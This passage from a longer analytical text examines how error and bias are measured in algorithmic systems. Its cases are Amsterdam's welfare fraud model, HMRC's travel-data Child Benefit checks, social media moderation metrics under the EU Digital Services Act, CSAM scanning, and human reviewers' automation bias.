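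The fullest technical account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Its journalists tested the model, Smart Check, and designed further tests that the city ran on confidential data. Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

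The label was "investigation worthy", which covers far more than fraud. The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied them subjectively. The model could therefore learn earlier investigators' prejudices along with their expertise. More than half the training cases had the label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

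Before using the model on live cases, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model. The last row is a calculation from the two rows above it.

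| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share worth investigating | 47% | 60% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On the measure in the second row, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. A conflict between the two measures is unavoidable when base rates differ this much.

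The table also shows that the first model improved little on random selection. About 60% of its flags on Dutch applicants were correct, but 47% of Dutch applications picked at random would have been worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants, the figures were 67% and 60%. These figures give likelihood ratios of about 1.7 and 1.35, lower than Pollanen's estimates for American pretrial tools. If only 7% of applications deserved investigation, a flag with a ratio of 1.7 would be correct about 11% of the time.

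To remove the bias, the developers reweighted the training cases. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the model's learned link between suspicion and facts that tend to go with a non-Western nationality. The gap in wrongful flags largely disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

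A council representing welfare recipients still opposed the project. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for a population with far fewer cases worth investigating than the training data. Raising it would have reduced the flags, but the low threshold does not explain the new bias.

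Some of that bias may have been due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both equally. The city also could not compare the model's decisions with caseworkers' decisions from the same period, because the model had replaced their first screening during the pilot. The project manager said the team could not "definitely" rule out discrimination and wanted about another year of testing.

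Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own tests. Stopping was reasonable because the model had failed to reduce investigations, but it left the caseworkers' bias in place. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, a public register entry for the abandoned model, still lists better judgment than staff as one of the model's advantages.

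### Travel records and Child Benefit

The UK's tax authority, HMRC, pays Child Benefit to 6.9 million families, most of whom lose their entitlement if they move abroad. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. To find families who had left, it asked the Home Office to check claimants against airline records and list those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The counts in the table come from the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

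| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a check for a UK job | 527 | 5,327 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Ineligible, as a share of all matches | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible, as a share of matches left after the job check | 61% | 49% |

HMRC's other Child Benefit checks find errors in about 50% of the claims they examine. The pilot's rate was higher, and the rollout's was roughly the same. Both were far better than random selection, since HMRC loses about 2% of its Child Benefit spending to fraud and error. Yet HMRC stopped payments to about 14,400 families who turned out to be eligible.

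In both the pilot and the rollout, HMRC stopped a family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. During the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. Those staff were not available for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers and moved the check to the end of the process. HMRC also failed to notice that the Home Office was now searching five years of travel records instead of one.

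The records showed booked flights, including ones people never took. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who lost their payments after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People often fly out of Northern Ireland and return through the Republic of Ireland, which leaves no record of their return. HMRC investigated 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 eligible, so 90% of those flags were wrong.

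The measured success rate also changed as HMRC worked through the cases. HMRC's chief executive gives monthly figures in a letter to Parliament (Marks, 2026). Only 8% of the cases closed by December 2025 were ineligible, but the share was 41% by February and had settled at 39% by July. The early figure was low because HMRC cleared eligible families first, many of them automatically, and took months to confirm that others were ineligible. HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, and almost half of the first 650 closed cases were ineligible. That share could also change a lot, because those cases were a small part of the nearly 4,100 enquiries HMRC had opened by then.

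Even the final labels are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, so some people labelled ineligible may have been entitled to the money. It also began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some people labelled eligible may not have qualified.

### Telephone claims in the United States

In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration began running anti-fraud software on benefit claims made by telephone, holding each claim for three days. *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cites an internal document showing that the software flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims, and that the agency considered two likely to be fraudulent. If the software flagged 1,000 claims, about 0.2% of them were likely fraudulent.

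The three-day holds slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. People whom the software never flagged also had to wait, so a count of false positives would miss most of the harm. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the agency soon dropped the holds.

Officials had campaigned against telephone fraud by saying that 40% of calls to change a claimant's bank details came from fraudsters. The agency had actually found that 40% of fraud involving bank details was associated with telephone calls. If there were 100 such frauds, and 40 of them occurred in a total of 100,000 calls, only 0.04% of the calls would be fraudulent.

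Leland Dudek, a former acting head of the agency, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. His figure covers telephone and internet transactions, including changes to bank details, while the document covers only new claims made by telephone, so both figures could be right. The count of two suspicious claims also excludes any fraud that the software missed. Finding that fraud would require checking claims the software had not flagged.

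### When flags save reviewers time

Flags can be much more useful when they point to a specific mistake that a reviewer can check in minutes. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated such flags for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, whether the caseworker or the claimant made the mistake, so an error does not imply fraud.

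The simulation takes errors from real audit records and adds simulated AI flags. In one strategy, staff search the cases that a statistical model rates as riskiest. In another, a language model compares the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. Of the 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6% or more, combining the two strategies brought 26 below 6%. Searching risky cases without AI flags brought 25 below 6%, but typically cost about seven times as much.

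Flags alone worked in only 19 jurisdictions, because the simulated AI can't detect a job that the claimant never mentioned.

Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of the flags are correct and doesn't vary that share separately. Each flag takes five minutes to check, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown. The average time needed to correct one error is therefore 5 minutes ÷ (0.8 × the share of flags that are correct). At a cost to the state of $30 an hour, this gives:

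| Share of flags that are correct | Flags checked per real error | Minutes per corrected error | Cost per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 7.8 | $3.90 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 15.6 | $7.80 |
| 20% | 5 | 31.3 | $15.60 |
| 5% | 20 | 125 | $62.50 |

Cutting the share of correct flags from 80% to 40% has the same effect on this cost as doubling the time each check takes. Chohlas-Wood tested ten-minute checks, and searching without flags still typically cost 4.2 times as much as the combined strategy. Flags would therefore probably still save money if only 40% were correct. Reviewers might find fewer errors, though, because in the simulation they don't search a flagged case any further, even if the flag is false.

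Part of the saving comes from assuming that flags make errors easier to correct. Without a flag, staff are assumed to take ten minutes to check one part of a file and to correct any errors there only half the time. They would therefore correct 3.2 times as many errors per hour by checking flags, even if flagged parts were no more likely to contain errors than those checked in an ordinary search. When Chohlas-Wood raised the assumed success rate of ordinary searches to 80%, the cost of those searches fell from seven times to 2.8 times that of the combined strategy.

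The simulation leaves out the cost of building the system and any harm from delayed benefits or extra requests for documents. Chohlas-Wood also describes AI's ability to find SNAP errors as largely unproven, so a state would need to test the system on real files before relying on the 80% figure.

### Public money and wrongful investigations

Governments have good reasons to look for incorrect payments. The UK overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25. During the pandemic, American unemployment insurance lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. Gilman, a strong critic of fraud algorithms, accepts that such theft is real but attributes most of it to organised criminals using stolen identities. Those criminals may leave very different traces from those left by a claimant who misunderstands a form.

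Selective checks can also spare honest people scrutiny. Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant until 2007, and the DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend an interview before it paid an advance. HMRC argued that investigating fewer than 1% of families was better than regularly asking all of them to prove they were still eligible. This is a strong argument for choosing whom to check, but it supports using a particular model only if that model chooses better than staff or a simple rule would.

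HMRC estimates that its first rollout saved £60 million before costs, or about £4,200 for each eligible family whose payments it stopped. Even if that saving outweighed the average harm to those families, HMRC could have avoided much of the harm and kept most of the money. Checking payroll records first would have spared many of the 5,327 families whom HMRC later cleared that way. HMRC now also gives people a month to reply before it suspends their payments.

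Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden". It then stopped payments to many of them before sending them a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By April 2026, it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

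## Content moderation and how error is measured across millions of decisions

HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout produced 23,794 matches for staff to investigate. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed about that many posts and comments in the European Union every four hours. Nobody can investigate that many removals one by one, so platforms have to estimate how often they are wrong, and the estimate depends heavily on the method they use.

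### From a post to a penalty

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company finds posts that break its rules. Matching software compares each post with text, images and videos that Meta has already judged to be violations, and the company usually removes exact or near-identical copies. This works well if the original judgment was right, but one wrong judgment can lead to the removal of every copy.

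Classifiers, models trained on moderators' past decisions, score posts that match nothing on the list. Depending on the score, the system may leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers start with the posts that seem most harmful, are spreading fastest or are most likely to break a rule. Software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU in that half-year. It made 99% of the removals for spam but only 11% of those for violence and incitement, where the meaning of a post often depends on context.

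Meta plans to hand more content moderation to large language models over the next few years. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), such models beat both the existing software and human reviewers in one test of spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

People can usually appeal a removal by asking the platform to look again. Facebook users who lose the appeal may be able to go to the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its decisions. People in the EU can also use an independent out-of-court dispute body.

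Flagged posts can quickly lead to a suspended account, because many platforms record a strike for each violation and suspend accounts that collect several. If a platform wrongly removes one comment in 1,000, someone who writes 3,000 comments a year can expect about three undeserved strikes. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, nearly all under its "account integrity" rules, which cover fake accounts among other things. Users appealed 3.8 million times and got 861,537 accounts back, but they had no access to Facebook while they waited. When American platforms find child sexual abuse material, they also report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to police.

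### What the published figures leave out

| Figure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Removals before any user report ÷ all removals | Wrongful removals, and violations that stayed up |
| Prevalence | Views of violating content ÷ all views | Wrongful removals |
| Reversal rate | Posts restored ÷ posts removed | Wrongful removals that nobody appealed |
| Appeal success rate | Posts restored ÷ appeals | Removals that nobody appealed |
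| Precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | Violations that stayed up |
| Recall | Correct removals ÷ all violating posts | Wrongful removals |

TikTok's proactive rate, the share of removed posts that it took down before anyone reported them, was 99.9% in Saudi Arabia in the last quarter of 2025, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. A platform can raise this rate by making more mistakes. Suppose it removes 900 posts before anyone reports them and 100 afterwards, a rate of 90%. If new software removes another 900 unreported posts, all of them harmless, the rate rises to about 95%.

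Prevalence is a better measure of what users see, because the platform estimates it by checking a sample of what people viewed. But it gives most weight to popular posts, so a threat that only its target reads barely affects it.

### Why reversals understate error

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 10% of the removals are wrong. Of the people whose posts it wrongly removed, 20% appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. Of the people whose posts did break the rules, 3% appeal, and none succeed.

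| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appealed | 20,000 | 27,000 | 47,000 |
| Restored | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 |

Dividing reversals by removals gives an error rate of 1.6%, when the true rate is 10%. The figure is too low because only 20% of wronged people appeal and only 80% of those appeals succeed (10% × 20% × 80% = 1.6%). If the platform hid the appeal button and half as many people appealed, its apparent error rate would fall to 0.8%, even though it made just as many mistakes. Dividing reversals by appeals instead gives 34%, which is far too high because wronged people are more likely to appeal than people whose content was rightly removed.

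Facebook's real figures leave a similarly wide range for the error rate. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 2,253,559 complaints about removals in the EU and restored 786,034 posts. The restored posts equal 3.3% of removals and 35% of complaints, though some complaints concerned removals from earlier periods. If Meta decided the complaints correctly, and users whose posts were wrongly removed were more likely to complain than others, the true error rate was between 3.3% and 35%.

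Users' willingness to appeal also varies. Facebook users complained about 21% of removals for hateful conduct but under 4% of removals for spam. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, gives an example of what appeals can reveal. In late 2024, removals and other actions against nudity on one of Meta's platforms roughly doubled. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was making more mistakes, but it doesn't show how many.

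Comparisons between languages have the same weakness. Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reverses. For Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The software may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese speakers may appeal more often. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1%, lower than for any of the 24 languages on Facebook. A user who saw only the overall rate would not know that Meta reversed more than a fifth of its automated actions on Italian posts.

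The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversals by platforms as a success. The total could mean appeals work well, platforms make many mistakes, or both. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved, but they reviewed only about 1,800 cases, brought by unusually determined users.

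### Checking random samples

Instead of relying on appeals, a platform can have people recheck a random sample of its decisions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company does this for removals. Reviewers label each sampled post as a violation or not, and precision is the share that were violations. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. If 100 of 1,000 sampled removals were wrong, the true error rate is probably within two percentage points of 10%.

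Meta counts wrongful removals by measuring precision separately for different rules and applying each result to the number of removals under that rule. It does this because spam removals vastly outnumber the rest, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose a platform removes 100 million spam posts with 98% precision and 5 million violent posts with 70% precision. Its overall precision is 96.7%, even though three in ten removals for violence are wrong.

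The platform also has to sample the posts it left up, and this takes far more work because violations are rare among them. Suppose it has a billion posts, correctly removes 900,000 and wrongly removes 100,000. Reviewers check 10,000 of the remaining posts and find ten violations. The true share of violations among those posts could easily be as low as 0.05% or as high as 0.18%, so the platform may be catching anywhere from 33% to 65% of all violations. It can narrow the range by checking more posts that scored just below the removal threshold and weighting the results accordingly. But it still has to check some low-scoring posts, because the classifier may be badly wrong about them.

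Rechecking works less well when reviewers disagree about what the rule means. Suppose 80% of removals are clearly right and the other 20% are borderline. If reviewers call half the borderline posts violations, measured precision is 90%. If new training leads them to call three quarters of those posts violations, measured precision rises to 95%, even though the platform has removed the same posts. A third reviewer can settle a disagreement without showing that the rule had one right answer. Publishing how often reviewers disagree would show how much of the measured error depends on interpretation.

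In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall. According to Davy, the company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these measures, although it already used them internally. Ambiguity doesn't justify publishing nothing, because the company could report each measure as a range.

Using AI to recheck posts can hide errors that the two systems share. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure prevalence as well as to enforce its rules. If the AI used for measurement misreads the same slang as the AI used for enforcement, it will count those mistakes as correct decisions.

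### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms publish regular reports on their moderation. Article 15 requires these reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million users in the EU) to break these indicators down by official EU language.

Since July 2025, platforms have had to report accuracy, precision and recall in a standard template. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) lets companies choose how to calculate these measures but requires them to describe their method. It also requires all three "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall, because nobody can calculate the share of violations a system finds from the removed content alone.

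The first standardised reports, published in early 2026, cover the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The last column, calculated from the other three, shows the share of tested posts that must have broken the rules.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
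|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The calculation uses the fact that every error is either a missed violation or a wrongful removal. If V is the share of tested posts that broke the rules, the two kinds of error must add up to the total error rate:

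1 − accuracy = V × (1 − recall) + V × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed nearly half of all violations. This is possible only if violations are very rare among the posts it counted. According to YouTube's own figures, its system found three violations in every 2,000 items. A program that removed nothing would have had almost exactly the same accuracy.

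At the other extreme, TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the tested posts broke the rules, which can't be true of everything people post there. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate. These percentages match TikTok's recall and precision, so TikTok seems to have calculated recall as a share of the violations it dealt with, which leaves out any that nobody found.

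Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from the same set of posts. A system with that precision and recall would be at least 88% accurate even if every post broke the rules, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from several systems or used a different sample for each measure.

These figures can't be used to rank the platforms. TikTok's recall is much higher than Facebook's, but that may only be because TikTok leaves undetected violations out of the calculation. The breakdowns by language are also hard to compare. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

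Even simple counts were inconsistent. Platforms must also send the Commission a record of each decision to restrict content, and these records should match the reports. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other restrictions that it imposed on user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the Commission's database held about 170,000.

The template is still useful because recall shows what share of violations Facebook misses. Platforms could make the figures comparable by stating which posts they tested, how they chose them and how many were violations.

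### Meta's fewer mistakes

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day. It later estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes changes the company announced that January. Automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and for lesser violations Meta would rely more on user reports before acting. Waiting for a report should raise precision, because reported posts are more likely to break the rules than posts in general. But it also leaves up violations that nobody reports.

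By the middle of 2025, mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A company can reduce the number of mistakes by removing fewer posts, without judging any post more accurately. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a document from Denmark's research ministry (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet), cites a Danish study that found Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If precision stayed the same, a cut that large would also reduce mistakes by 74%.

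Meta's first worldwide precision figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta described the same mistakes as about one in ten removals and as less than one in 1,000 pieces of content, which is much smaller because it is a share of everything people posted. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that these percentages represent more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months.

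Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. Some of the apparent improvement on the December 2024 estimate of one or two mistakes in ten could come from counting different removals. The earlier estimate left out large spam attacks, while Meta's description of its newer method includes spam, which may be easier to judge.

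Averages can also hide short failures. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, but that its rate of mistakes otherwise stayed consistent. A precision figure for the whole quarter might barely show the bug's effect.

Prevalence is the best public evidence of whether Meta missed more violations after the change. The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and from Meta's later reports.

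| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% | More people sharing such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how samples were labelled |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
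| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence roughly tripled, but the figures before and after the change in training aren't comparable. The rise in early 2025 is better evidence of a trade-off, because Meta partly attributed it to making fewer mistakes. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on whether the extra violent posts did more harm than the avoided wrongful removals would have done, and neither precision nor prevalence measures harm.

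### Scanning for child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case because both kinds of error can be devastating. A missed image may leave a child with an abuser, while a false report may lead the police to investigate an innocent parent. Platforms match files against known abuse images, use classifiers to look for new ones and analyse conversations for signs of grooming. Matching should make the fewest mistakes, because it only has to recognise a copy. A classifier has to judge whether a stranger in a picture is under 18, and software that looks for grooming has to infer what an adult intends.

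Claims about accuracy often conflate these tasks. For example, the European Commission's figure of up to 99.9% for existing technologies can be read in several ways. Suppose a platform scans a billion messages, 10,000 of them contain abuse material, and the software finds them all. If 99.9% of flags are right, there are about ten false flags. If the software instead correctly passes 99.9% of innocent messages, it wrongly flags a million, and 99% of its flags are wrong because abuse material is so rare.

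Meta's data provide little help. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 377,837 Facebook items in the EU under its rules on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. It received 55,618 complaints and restored 25,689 items, or 46% of the number of complaints. But the category covers nudity as well as abuse, so some of the restored posts may have been innocent family photographs that Meta would never have reported. People who knowingly share abuse images also have good reason not to appeal, which pushes up the success rate of appeals.

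Meta says Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports worldwide to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025. If 1% of them were wrong, that would be more than 26,000 false reports. The number of reports is sometimes quoted as a measure of success, but it would also rise if the software made more false reports.

Police can check a report much more thoroughly than a platform can, so the share of reports that turn out to involve a crime is valuable evidence, but it isn't the same as the software's precision. An image may be legal in the country where the police receive the report, or a correct report may contain too little information to identify anyone. For someone whose home the police search, it makes little difference whether the mistake came from the software, the platform's reviewer or another country's law.

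Supporters of scanning reply that missed abuse is far worse than a false flag, and that people check reports before anyone acts on them. Under the formula for setting a lender's threshold, if missing abuse is 1,000 times as bad as showing an innocent message to a reviewer, any flag with at least a 0.1% chance of being right is worth checking. Even a system whose flags are wrong 99% of the time would pass that test. Opponents would object that people have a right to private messages regardless of how the two harms compare.

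The same reasoning does not justify closing an account or calling the police based on a flag alone. If missing abuse is ten times as bad as wrongly putting someone through a police investigation, a report should have at least a 9% chance of being right. A flag that is right 1% of the time falls well short of that, so the reviewer has to look at the content before the platform reports it. False reports can also harm children, because investigating innocent families leaves less time to find abused children.

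## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

People who argue for scanning private messages assume that a reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. Police forces assume the same about face matches, and welfare agencies about fraud flags. In some experiments, reviewers accept mistakes they could have spotted, and in others they ignore advice they should have taken.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

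Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of mistake it causes. An investigator makes an error of commission by stopping an honest claimant's benefits because of a flag, and an error of omission by overlooking an obvious forgery because the software raised no flag.

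Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's output more than equally good human advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Reviewers also make mistakes that don't come from these biases. Someone who accepts a false match between two very similar faces may simply be unable to tell them apart. An experiment demonstrates automation bias only if it shows that people do worse with a wrong output than they would have done alone, or that they accept an output they could see was wrong. To demonstrate algorithm aversion, it has to compare how people respond to a machine's advice with how they respond to a person's. Many experiments meet these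 requirements only in part.

### What review does to the running example

In the running example, 5,850 flags reach the reviewer, of which 900 are correct and 4,950 are wrong. Suppose the reviewer rejects 79% of the wrong flags and confirms 67% of the correct ones. The agency then acts against 603 people who have the property and about 1,040 who don't. PPV rises from 15.4% to about 37%, but the reviewer wrongly rejects a third of the true cases the system had found. The reviewer never sees the 100 people the system missed and so can't offset this loss. The agency therefore finds 603 of the 1,000 people who have the property, instead of 900.

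Accuracy rises from 94.95% to 98.6% because the reviewer removes far more false positives than true positives. An agency that published only the second figure would seem to have improved on every measure.

These results depend both on how well the reviewer can tell correct flags from wrong ones and on how readily the reviewer accepts a flag. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures the two separately. The reviewer's ability is d′, calculated as:

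d′ = z(share of correct flags confirmed) − z(share of wrong flags accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. All three reviewers in the table have a d′ of about 1.25, so they are about equally good at telling correct flags from wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Correct flags confirmed | Wrong flags accepted | True cases found | People wrongly acted against | PPV |
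|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| Trusting | 90% | 51% | 810 | 2,525 | 24% |
| The reviewer above | 67% | 21% | 603 | 1,040 | 37% |
| Sceptical | 30% | 4% | 270 | 198 | 58% |

Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to trust the system, and algorithm aversion makes them more sceptical of it. The best level of trust depends on how harmful it is to accept the system's mistakes compared with overruling its correct decisions.

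The system's accuracy and the reviewer's accuracy, measured separately, are not enough to work out how accurate the two are together. A reviewer who correctly clears 95% of randomly chosen innocent people may clear far fewer of the innocent people the system flags, because those are the ones who look most like the people the agency is seeking. Seeing the flag may also change the reviewer's judgement. The agency therefore has to test reviewers on flags from the same system whose flags they will check.

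Human review can help and still leave many errors. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator, about half the rate for findings the computer had made alone. But the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

### Faces that fool software and people

The rates of 79% and 67% come from Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They asked 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces to review pairs of photographs chosen using four commercial face recognition algorithms. Each algorithm missed at most 1% of true matches at every setting tested.

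The researchers compared about 2,300 good-quality photographs with one another, making nearly nine million comparisons. They sorted the false matches into three bands by how strict a threshold each would pass. The loosest band contained pairs that would pass a threshold allowing one false match in 1,000 comparisons but fail at one in 10,000. The strictest contained pairs that would pass at one in 100,000 but fail at one in a million. From each band, they took the three pairs that each algorithm scored as most similar.

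Every volunteer saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. Volunteers had no time limit and answered on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a decision that the people were different.

| Threshold band | False matches that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|
| Loosest | 8.5% |
| Middle | About 10% |
| Strictest | 21% |

The middle figure is calculated from the published d′ and the reviewers' measured readiness to say "same". Reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches, but the researchers had chosen the true matches with the lowest scores, so reviewers would probably accept more of the ordinary ones.

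Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make review harder, because the few remaining false matches involve people who look very alike. Strict settings still reduce the total number of errors. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. With a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would accept just under 90 of them at the rates in the study. With a threshold of one in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers would accept two or three. A police force should choose the stricter setting if it wants to avoid false matches, but it shouldn't assume its officers will catch the remaining ones as easily as before.

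Reviewers' performance also depended on the algorithm. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last. A buyer comparing the four on accuracy alone would not have noticed this difference. But each percentage is based on only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each pair, so the results for those pairs are reliable, but the algorithms could have ranked differently on three other pairs.

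The volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict or know how accurate it was, so the study measures how well people can tell similar faces apart and leaves out any automation bias. An officer who has just received an alert might accept more false matches. Images in practice are also often worse than those in the study, and larger databases contain more lookalikes. Trained examiners, though, would probably do better than these volunteers. The high share of pairs showing different people may also have encouraged volunteers to answer "different", which would make them look better at rejecting false matches and worse at confirming true ones.

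### Military experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

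People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. They showed no general preference for human or AI sources. They switched most often for a human analyst when the source was well tested, but more often for the AI when the source was still in testing.

In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Following advice may be sensible for someone who can't do the task. To separate bias from ignorance, researchers need cases where the person could have seen that the advice was wrong.

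Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Their analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%.

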